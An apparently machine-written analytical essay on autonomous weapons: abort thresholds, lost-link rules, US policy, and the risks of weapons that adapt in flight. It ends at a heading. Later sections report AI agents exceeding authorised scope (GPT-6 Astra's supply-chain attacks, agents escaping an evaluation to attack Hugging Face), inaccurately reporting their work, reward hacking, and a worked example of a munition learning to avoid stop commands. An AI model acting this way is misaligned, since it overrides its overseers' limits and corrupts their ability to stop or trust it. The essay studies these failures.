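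Aborting may also lead to the deaths of soldiers under fire who were depending on the strike. This can happen only if the weapon was about to hit the enemy, because destroying a bus would not have saved them. Protecting the soldiers is therefore part of the value of a rightful attack and belongs in *V*. Counting it in *C* makes the weapon too likely to attack.

A ship's defensive gun is a simple example. Suppose a missile would do 100 units of harm to the ship, and shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake would also do 100. The designers should enter the missile's harm as *V* and set *C*, the cost of aborting, to zero, because holding fire does no harm if the object is a friendly aircraft. The threshold is then 100/200, and the gun should fire only if the object is more likely to be a missile than an aircraft. If the designers instead entered the missile's harm as *C* and set *V* to zero,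 the threshold would be 100/100, and the gun would fire at anything its sensors detected.

Designers can also make aborting less dangerous by building a munition that can land safely or make its warhead harmless, and planners can help by choosing in advance an empty place where it can end its flight. Reducing *C* from 12 to 1 in the first example lowers the threshold from 20 to 10 percent, so a weapon that can abort safely should abort more readily.

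### What a weapon does when the link fails

If the link to a remotely operated aircraft is lost, the operator cannot check the target again, so designers give the aircraft a rule to follow. The usual options are to return, loiter or self-destruct, and a weapon may also continue its attack.

| Rule | What it is meant to achieve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Bring the weapon back to people who can make it safe | It needs fuel and a reliable position, and may cross civilian airspace or look like an enemy to its own side |
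| Loiter | Give the link time to recover | The fuel may run out first, or the enemy may shoot the weapon down |
| Self-destruct | End the danger quickly | Fragments may hit people, and the mechanism may not work |
| Continue | Complete the mission despite the lost link | The weapon acts on old information, and no person can stop it |

Designers can combine these rules. A munition might loiter for ten minutes, then fly back if the link has not recovered, or end its flight in an empty area if it lacks the fuel to return. The last step matters most because it has to work when the others have failed.

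The weapon also needs a rule for how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. Radio contact often fails for a moment, and a munition that aborted every time would rarely complete a mission. But a munition flying at 50 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres during a 30-second wait. The permitted delay should therefore be shorter when the weapon is close to a target, and there may be no time to wait if it is about to pass the last point at which it can stop the attack itself.

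Accidents with two unarmed US military aircraft show that a lost-link rule can fail. On 2 August 2010 the Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. It was supposed to return to its base by itself. Instead it flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back. *The New York Times* reported that month that the Navy blamed a software problem.

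On 31 January 2017 the Army lost contact with a Shadow, a small surveillance aeroplane, that had taken off from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona. It turned up about nine days later in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, more than 600 miles away, according to the Army. The Army never regained contact, so nobody could intervene as the Fire Scout's operators had.

Two accidents are poor evidence of how often such rules fail, since US forces have flown uncrewed aircraft a great many times. But they illustrate a weakness of any safeguard that runs only in an emergency. Operators seldom see such a safeguard work in normal use, so a fault can go unnoticed, and whatever broke the link may also have damaged the software or navigation that the rule depends on. Engineers should therefore test the rule by cutting the link at many points in a flight, including while other parts are failing.

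### The military case for continuing

If a weapon aborts whenever it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, without having to destroy it. If the enemy can jam 60 percent of missions, the weapon will complete at most 40 percent, however accurate it is. The enemy will also have good reason to buy more jammers, so the completion rate is likely to fall further.

The threshold rule considers one mission at a time, so it leaves out how an abort affects later ones. Each abort seems to sacrifice little, but a policy of aborting after every lost link may make the weapon useless for the whole war. Commanders could reasonably argue that continuing is also valuable because it shows the enemy that jamming does not work.

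Militaries may also want weapons that can act faster than people can. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. It includes a warning that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, because the doctrine is about what the military may need in future. Speed is a separate argument from jamming, because a military that accepts autonomy in case its links fail could still require human approval whenever they work.

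### Evidence from Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both jam drones heavily, and both have built drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. The best-known figures on their hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. She estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need nearly seven drones for each hit without autonomous navigation, but only one or two with it.

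These are rough estimates, and no public trial has compared similar drones against similar targets under the same jamming. Drone makers and the units that use their products also have reasons to report good results. Still, the software probably does improve the success rate. Even if the true rate with the software were half the estimate, at 35–40 percent, it would be about double the upper estimate for ordinary drones. But the hits in these figures include any strike that reached its target, whether or not the target was legitimate.

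Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 shows how uncertain such figures can be. Ukraine used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia and said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that about 20 had been hit, and roughly half of those destroyed. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to the Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The drones could then correct their flight after losing the radio signal and choose which targets to attack first. Neither count shows how many drones had to do this. The task was also fairly easy, because parked bombers don't move and look very different from civilian vehicles.

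There is some evidence that some drones go further and select their own targets. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, which Russia began using in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition. Just Security reports that it can operate under jamming and can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukraine has access to the wreckage, but it is at war with Russia, which built the weapon. Even if the software can select targets, it may not have done so in every attack.

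On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which found that people had directed the drone towards the petrol station and that its software then chose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. Commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators had examined the wreckage and found a small Nvidia computer and software that seemed to recognise objects by sight. It is unclear whether the operators had lost contact with the drone when the software chose its target. If the investigation is right, better recognition would not necessarily have protected anyone, because people had already sent the drone to a place full of civilians.

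Ukraine's experience is therefore fairly good evidence that on-board software helps a drone reach a target that a person has selected. There seem to be no comparable public figures on how often drones choose a legitimate target when they select a new one after losing contact.

### Permission to continue that expires

A target is as rightful just after the link fails as it was just before. If an operator has identified a tank and the enemy jams the signal five seconds before impact, *p* is about the same as it was with the link working. Aborting then would let the jamming succeed and protect hardly anyone. But as time passes, the crew may surrender or a bus may stop beside the tank, and no operator will see it.

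Suppose *p* is 2 percent when the operator last sees the target and rises by one percentage point a minute. With a threshold of 10 percent, the weapon should continue for at most eight minutes after losing contact. The actual rate would be low for a warship far out at sea and high for a truck in a town. A lost-link rule could therefore let the weapon continue against a target that a person has selected, but only for a short time set before launch.

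Some weapons already come close to this. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the link to their operators, who normally flew them until the final dive. The operator's last look at the target therefore usually came shortly before impact.

The same article describes a much harder case. A commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation. They would have to identify the commander's intended targets without human help. If the communications link still works, the drones could hold while the commander decides. Otherwise, they should probably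 abort unless the commander approved such a search before launch, in an area where nothing else looks like a tank.

If a weapon is always permitted to continue after losing its link, an enemy can jam the link and set out decoys that have to deceive only the software, not an operator. Permitting the weapon to continue therefore keeps jamming from stopping the attack, but may make the weapon more vulnerable to decoys.

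Militaries can also make the link harder to disrupt. Both sides in Ukraine use drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming does not affect. The fibre limits their range and can snag or break, so it does not suit every mission, but it keeps a person in control in many places where radio fails. If a drone returns after losing contact, the army can also send it out again another day instead of losing it.

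None of this fully answers the military objection. A munition that has to find its own target deep inside a jammed area cannot rely on a fibre-optic cable or on an operator having recently seen the target, so under the rule proposed here it will sometimes abort justified attacks. An army that accepts the rule will lose a significant number of useful strikes to jamming. The alternative is to let the weapon choose targets by itself while the enemy is jamming it, which lets the enemy decide when human supervision ends.

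### What US policy requires

The main US policy on these weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time frame, an area and other constraints that fit the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon cannot do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement", which means it must abort or hold. It cannot obtain input while the link is down, so it must then either abort or hold in case contact returns.

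The clause also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It appears twice in the directive, once as general policy and once among the things senior officials must verify before approving the formal development of certain autonomous weapons.

A lost link does not by itself trigger the clause. A loitering munition that loses contact can continue if it stays within its permitted area and time, unless its commander has made a working link one of the constraints. A weapon like the Harpy, which nobody can recall after launch, could in principle comply throughout its mission. The clause works only if the weapon can detect that it cannot stay within its limits.

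The directive treats jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. The glossary says that minimising failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The threshold rule involves the same kind of trade-off, though the directive gives no number for the acceptable level.

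The Department of Defense's earlier version of the clause set a limit only on time. Scharre (2023), in a commentary on the new version, points out that it adds a limit on area and a reference to other constraints. He also notes that it softens a requirement. Testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The softer requirement may also be more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle.

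The 2012 version also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform not select and attack targets that no operator had chosen if it lost contact. The 2023 version has no such rule. A weapon designed to select its own targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials. Those officials could approve it, whereas the old rule prohibited the design for semi-autonomous weapons.

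The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive applies this waiver to the review and its checks, but not to the general policy that a weapon must abort or seek input. A weapon exempted by waiver should therefore still comply with that policy, but nobody has to verify beforehand that it will. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urged the United States to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against urgent attacks do not need the senior review, even without a waiver.

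The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed that it was last updated in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week, still treated the update as pending, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version since.

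It is also uncertain how closely the Pentagon follows its own policies. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage or were not weapons. But under Directive 3000.09, officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place before they field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. Without such monitoring, the Pentagon might not find out that a weapon had continued when it should have aborted.

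## What changes when the weapon adapts during the mission

Engineers test a weapon and commanders set its limits before launch. If its behaviour changes in flight, some of that work may no longer apply. How much still applies depends on what changed. People use "adaptive" both for a munition that flies around a storm and for one that revises its criteria for identifying targets.

### Four kinds of adaptation

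The mildest kind of adaptation is replanning, in which the software stays the same throughout the mission but computes a new plan when the situation changes. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. It can change an interceptor's speed or course in flight if the incoming missile's path changes, for instance because of bad weather.

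A weapon that learns during the mission changes its own software. Its response to each sensor reading depends on parameters, often millions of numbers, that engineers usually keep constant after training. If the weapon keeps adjusting them in flight, the same reading can lead to one action at the start of the mission and another at the end.

People can also update the software between missions, for example by retraining a classifier on pictures from last week's fighting. A person specifies this change, so it is adaptation only in a loose sense, but the weapon that takes off the next day still differs from the one engineers tested.

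In the fourth kind of adaptation, each weapon in a group responds to what the others do. If one is lost, for example, another might take over part of the search. The group can then behave in new ways even if the software in each weapon stays the same.

| Kind | What changes | Who approved it | Whether earlier tests still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning with fixed software | The plan | Nobody approved the new plan, but people approved the program that produced it | Yes, in conditions like those of the tests |
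| Learning during the mission | The parameters that link readings to actions | Nobody, beyond allowing the weapon to learn | Only to the version that took off |
| Updates between missions | The software or its training data | Whoever released the update | Partly, so engineers have to repeat any test the update could affect |
| Mutual adjustment in a group | How the weapons divide the work | People approved each weapon, and perhaps the rules for cooperating | Tests of single weapons do not cover the group |

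The first row is reassuring only if the program's range of possible plans is narrow. An interceptor can do little except turn and change speed. A planner that receives a broad goal and has many possible actions can combine them in ways that no test covered, even though its software is unchanged.

### Searching a box for radars

Suppose a group of loitering munitions is allowed to search a box 10 kilometres on each side and attack enemy radars. (The figures are again invented.) The munitions share what they detect. Of the first ten radars they find, eight are within a kilometre of the edge. That strip covers only 36 of the 100 square kilometres, so the radars found so far are about seven times as dense there as in the middle.

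Searching the strip first is a sensible response and stays within the mission. The commander approved the whole box, the type of target and the time allowed, and none of these has changed.

A weapon that followed the pattern across the boundary would be changing the mission. The edge of the box is only a line on a planner's map, so if radars cluster just inside it, there may well be more just outside. But a search that went one kilometre beyond each side would cover 144 square kilometres, and nobody has checked the extra 44 for hospitals, civilian traffic or friendly forces.

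The software might also start to accept weaker evidence near the edge, which is harder to notice. Suppose it attacks when an object is at least 70 percent likely to be an enemy radar. It picks up a signal that is four times as likely to come from an enemy radar as from a civilian one. In the middle of the box there is one enemy radar for every ten civilian ones, so the odds are

*1/10 × 4 = 0.4, a probability of 29 percent*

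If civilian radars are equally common everywhere, the odds at the edge start seven times as high:

*7/10 × 4 = 2.8, a probability of 74 percent*

The munition would therefore attack at the edge but not in the middle, even though the signal and threshold are the same. A human analyst might make the same inference, which is sound if the pattern is real. But the munitions learned the pattern from their own classifications, which nobody has checked. If some of those eight radars were civilian ones at a harbour, each mistake makes the next signal from there look more like a target. This change should count as rewriting the mission, because the weapon now attacks objects that the tested version would not have attacked.

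| Change | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|
| Search the edge first | Stays within it |
| Spend most of the flight at the edge | Stays within it, if the commander accepted the risk in every part of the box |
| Accept weaker evidence at the edge | Rewrites the standard for identifying a target |
| Search a kilometre outside the box | Rewrites the area |
| Attack trucks that often park beside radars | Rewrites the target type |
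| Keep searching after time runs out | Rewrites the duration |

The condition in the second row matters because a weapon can become more dangerous without breaking any limit. Suppose another box contains four civilian radars, three of them in the strip, and a munition has only enough fuel to search half the box. A search spread evenly across the box would find two of the four on average, but one that starts with the edge would find about 3.2. If the munition has a 5 percent chance of misidentifying each radar it finds, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.10 to 0.16. A commander who considered only the average risk across the box would underestimate the risk of this search.

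States have considered limits on how weapons adapt. The CCW expert group has discussed a measure on changes to mission parameters, and China treats "evolution" beyond human expectations as one mark of an unacceptable weapon.

### Exploiting a badly specified objective

Machine learning researchers have documented several ways a learning system can fail. Their experiments mostly used games and language models, so they show how these failures happen but not how often they would occur in a weapon.

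One failure begins when designers want something hard to measure and reward something easier to measure instead. The learning system tries many variations and keeps those that raise its score. If it can score well without doing the task, it may well learn to do so.

In 2016 OpenAI trained software to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The software learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored 20 percent more on average than human players. The designers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

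Much more capable systems still exploit flaws in how they are scored. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model did so in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1 percent of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. How often this happens thus depends heavily on the task and on how easy the scoring is to exploit.

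Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that is tasked with reducing enemy presence and measures its success by how much gunfire it detects. It starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. The example is hypothetical, but a real weapon that learned in flight would face the same problem because it would have to score its own attacks. If it counts a success whenever a radar signal stops after an attack, destroying a harbour radar will score as well as destroying a military one.

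### Pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. This happens when two goals call for the same behavior throughout training. The system gets the same reward whichever goal it learns, and nobody can tell which one it learned until conditions arise in which the two call for different behavior.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that software can keep its skills in a new situation but apply them to the wrong goal. They trained software to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right in all 100,000 training levels. When they moved it, the character still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in just a few percent of the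 training levels made the failure much less common.

That remedy works if the designers think to move the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that look for training levels where the software falls furthest short of what it could achieve. These methods were better at preventing the failure than ordinary random variation, though not in every case.

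Suppose every enemy radar in a weapon's training data stood next to a generator truck. The weapon could learn to look for generators and still pass all its tests. If the enemy then moves its radars away from the trucks, the weapon may fly skilfully towards a generator at a field hospital. A monitor that only checks how well the weapon flies would not detect the error.

### Losing earlier behaviour

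A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of parameters. When it learns from new examples, it adjusts these parameters to do better on those examples. Nothing in the new examples penalises it for getting worse at something else, so it can lose earlier behaviour without any drop in performance on the new task.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary collection of harmless instructions. The model gave fully harmful answers to 5.5 percent of the harmful requests in their test before the retraining and 31.8 percent afterwards, although nobody had tried to make it less safe.

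More recent work found that the damage can spread beyond the subject of the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave malicious or similarly misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The amount of forgetting also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models trained by trial and error kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained to imitate examples, even when both did equally well on the new task.

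A munition that learns to find camouflaged radars might therefore become worse at recognising a red cross on a vehicle. Engineers could detect this on the ground by repeating the old tests after each round of learning. The weapon can repeat them in flight only if it carries the tests and has time to run them.

### Group behaviour that no single weapon shows

Weapons that respond to one another can amplify a small error. Return to the middle of the search box, where a weak signal from a civilian radar gives a 29 percent probability of an enemy one. A single munition would not attack. Now suppose that three munitions pick up the same signal, share their findings and treat them as independent evidence:

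*1/10 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 6.4, a probability of 86 percent*

All three munitions would now attack. Their calculation is wrong because it counts one piece of evidence three times, but no test of a single munition could reveal the mistake.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli observed a group effect of this sort in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired language models from groups of 24 to 200 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list, without telling the models that they belonged to a group. The groups settled on shared names and strongly favoured some of them, even when models tested alone showed no such preference.

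A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown how they would coordinate. Engineers therefore have to test weapons in groups of the size an army will use, including what happens when some members are lost or report false findings.

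### Why learning undermines tests

If engineers run 3,000 realistic simulated missions without a wrongful attack, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. But that result applies only to the set of parameters they tested. If the weapon can adjust itself in either of two ways at each of 20 points during a flight, it could end up as any of 2²⁰, or about a million, versions. Testing each of them 3,000 times would take more than three billion runs.

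Engineers can avoid some of this by testing the learning procedure as a whole. They let the weapon learn during each simulated mission and count the wrongful attacks at the end. Then 3,000 missions without a wrongful attack again support a limit of one in 1,000, and no one has to examine each version separately.

However, the simulated experiences have to resemble the real ones. A fixed classifier's output depends on the current reading, but a learning classifier's output also depends on every reading since launch, and possibly on their order. There are far more possible sequences of readings than single readings, so tests cover a smaller share of them. An enemy can also influence what the weapon learns. A few decoys could teach it something false that persists after it has flown past them, whereas a decoy can mislead a fixed classifier only while it is in view.

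### Why learning undermines legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The lawyers who do this rely on test results, so they face the same problem as the engineers. They are also supposed to review the weapon before it is used, when the behaviour it will learn in flight does not yet exist.

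Lawyers generally agree that changing an existing weapon can make it "new" and require another review. Buchan thinks only material changes do so. In his view, making a drone smaller and lighter would not require another review, but modifying defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks would. He therefore rejects the view of some states and scholars that AI weapons need continuous review.

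Buchan's threshold seems workable for updates between missions, because somebody knows an update has happened and can ask whether it is material. It is much harder to apply to learning during a mission. Someone would first have to notice that the weapon's behaviour had changed, and by then it may have carried out an attack that nobody reviewed.

US Army policy raises a similar difficulty. If soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid, according to *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by two Army officers. The officers ask when retraining a system on new enemy tactics should count as such a change, but don't answer. If learning in flight also counted, a munition's legal opinion might become invalid between launch and attack.

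One solution is for each review to cover everything the weapon could plausibly learn before the next review. If the weapon learns in flight, the lawyers would have to assess all of this before launch. That is feasible if the weapon can learn only how strongly the wind is blowing, but probably not if it retrains its classifier on whatever its camera records. A fleet adds to the work, because 100 munitions that have learned different things have to be reviewed as 100 different weapons. An army could avoid this by restoring the reviewed software in every munition after each flight.

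Drone swarms need their own legal review, in addition to the review of each drone. Buchan regards attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method of warfare, and Article 36 covers methods as well as weapons. He notes that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews at all.

The people who use such a weapon could not easily escape responsibility by saying that nobody predicted what it would learn. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not exactly how it will occur, so a learning system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. The paper is mainly about companies and promotes its authors' own scheme for tying AI systems to legally responsible people, but its reasoning seems equally sensible for an army. Anyone who lets a weapon learn which objects to attack can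 foresee that it may learn to attack the wrong ones.

### The case for adaptation

A weapon that stays the same may become useless, or more dangerous, as the war changes. The Lieber Institute article describes a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognised the tanks as military targets. In such cases, weapons may need updates within hours. The article therefore proposes that legal advisers in the field carry out preliminary reviews, that regional headquarters approve some changes to systems that have already passed a full review, and that a central board deal quickly with the most urgent cases.

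These proposals concern updates between missions, so a person still approves each one. They are a reasonable answer to the tyres, because a weapon that fails to recognise a tank leaves it alone, and the army loses a target for a few hours. The danger is greater if the enemy makes a school bus look like a military vehicle. But as soon as commanders learn of the trick, they can stop using the weapon or keep it out of places with buses, without waiting for an update.

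Weather is a better reason for learning in flight, because haze or rain can arrive after launch and spoil a classifier's results within minutes. Software can adjust to such conditions by itself, but this is risky over long periods. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested methods for adapting image classifiers to conditions that kept changing. In the long run, all but one of the existing methods performed worse than a classifier that did not adapt. Resetting an adapting classifier to its original state at regular intervals worked at least as well as any of them.

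Adaptation could also protect civilians by reducing misidentifications. For example, a weapon might learn from clearer images that certain vehicles in its area are ambulances. A rule could therefore let a weapon narrow its target criteria in flight but never widen them, so that anything it attacked would still have to meet the original, tested criteria.

This rule also has drawbacks. An enemy could teach the weapon to ignore real targets. A munition that rejects one target will continue its search and may misidentify something else it would otherwise never have reached. The original criteria limit the risk of misidentifying each object to the level measured in tests, but the overall risk may still rise because the munition may encounter more objects.

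### Adapting navigation while freezing targeting

A common-sense compromise lets the weapon adapt how it flies but not what it attacks. It may learn to correct for wind, save fuel or find its position without satellite signals. The target profiles, classifier, thresholds and preset limits stay as they were at launch, in memory that the learning software cannot write to. Run-time assurance, frozen in the same way, can keep the weapon inside its area even while its navigation software is learning.

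Navigation can still affect target identification, because the route determines what the camera sees. Suppose a frozen classifier misidentifies 2 percent of buses seen from the side and 12 percent seen from behind. If a tenth of its views are from behind and the rest are from the side, its overall error rate is 3 percent. If the navigator then learns a route that saves fuel but puts the munition behind vehicles in six out of ten views, the error rate rises to 8 percent, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

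The result could be worse if the navigator is rewarded for completed attacks. It would learn to approach from whatever angle makes the classifier most likely to report a target, including the angle from which a bus looks most like a truck. This is the CoastRunners problem again, with the frozen classifier as the flawed scoring system.

Designers can prevent much of this by rewarding the navigator only for things like fuel use and accurate positioning, and by allowing attacks only from heights and angles that engineers have tested. They should also test the classifier on the views that the learned routes produce. Under those conditions, the compromise seems clearly better than letting the whole weapon learn. Its drawback is that the weapon cannot respond to a new disguise until it returns and people update it. A munition that flies into its target never returns, so the army has to update the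 next one instead.

### Whether AI agents stayed within scope in 2026

The best recent evidence on whether advanced AI stays within set limits comes from software agents, not weapons. These agents are language models that receive a goal and carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Their parameters normally stay fixed while they work, so their adaptation is the mildest of the four kinds, but they can still choose from a very wide range of plans.

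In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of simulated cybersecurity tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block attacks before running the tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the authorised scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In these attacks, GPT-6 Astra planted malicious code in software that other people rely on. It still did so occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

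GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A weapon that pauses to ask for human input could fail in the same way if it treats anything other than clear approval from a person as permission to attack.

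The main weakness of these tests is that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation. But agents also took unauthorised action outside simulations, in 19 of 122 attempts during AISI tests with live internet access in July 2026, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Some of it targeted real people, though AISI knew of no resulting harm. OpenAI says nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the internet, which may have contributed. AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident, partly because of how it designed the tests.

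OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra are much better. The company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and reported 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also tested whether the models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time and Astra never did, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

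Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within scope in OpenAI's tests but worse in AISI's. The tasks and safeguards differed, so the two results are compatible, but they show that a perfect score in one test can be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

The next version did worse even in OpenAI's own tests. In late September the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and inaccurately described what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope, according to Digital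 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

These percentages cannot be used as estimates for weapons. A loitering munition with a simple search program cannot invent a false identity or look for a way around its instructions. The comparison is more relevant to planned systems that would receive a broad goal and work out their own attack, especially if they are built on language models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect militaries to use such models alongside their current tools. They also cite war games in which language models escalated conflicts without being told to, though these too were simulations.

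For planners of that kind, the tests support two modest conclusions. Telling a capable planner to stay within scope is not enough to keep it there, so designers should enforce the limit with something the planner cannot change. A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next, even when the same company trains both and is trying to make the new one safer.

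## Whether an adaptive system will obey a stop command

A stop command is a limit that people try to impose during the mission, and it protects people only if the weapon obeys it. Three quite different explanations are possible when a weapon continues after its operator has ordered it to stop.

| Explanation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon cannot receive the command, or can no longer carry it out | An enemy jams the link, or the message arrives too late for the munition to turn away | A better link, and a weapon that aborts by itself |
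| The weapon ignores the command by design | The software rejects any message without a valid code | A different rule |
| The weapon has learned to avoid the command | The navigation software has learned routes on which stop commands seldom arrive | A different way of learning, or no learning after launch |

Witnesses on the ground would see the same thing in each case, so investigators would need the weapon's records to find out what had happened. Of these cases, only learned avoidance resembles resistance. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause this. A munition whose communications are jammed is a simple example.

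### Why pursuing a goal can be enough

A machine usually can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A coffee robot doesn't need a wish to survive for this to matter. If its software compares plans by their expected score, a plan that somebody may interrupt will score lower than the same plan without interruptions.

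Suppose a munition's software scores 10 points for each completed attack and nothing for an attack that the operator calls off. (The figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) Operators call off 30 percent of attacks, so the direct route to the target scores 7 on average. A route behind a hill loses 1 point for the extra fuel, but the hill blocks the radio link, so the munition completes every attack and scores 9. Software that learned its routes by trial and error would end up taking the route behind the hill, even if it had no information about operators.

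The problem is that the score counts an attack on a bus as a success. Suppose all the attacks that operators call off are wrongful, and a wrongful attack scores −20. The hill route is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 0, while the direct route is still worth 7. But this correction works only if someone tells the software which attacks were wrongful, which is difficult when the link was down and nobody has examined the site.

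Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the general argument that intelligent systems will avoid being stopped needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Avoiding a stop may help with one goal and harm another, so we cannot predict what the system will do without knowing how it weighs them. This is a fair objection to claims about all intelligent systems, but it is less reassuring for a munition whose objective counts only completed attacks.

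### The drone that never turned on its operator

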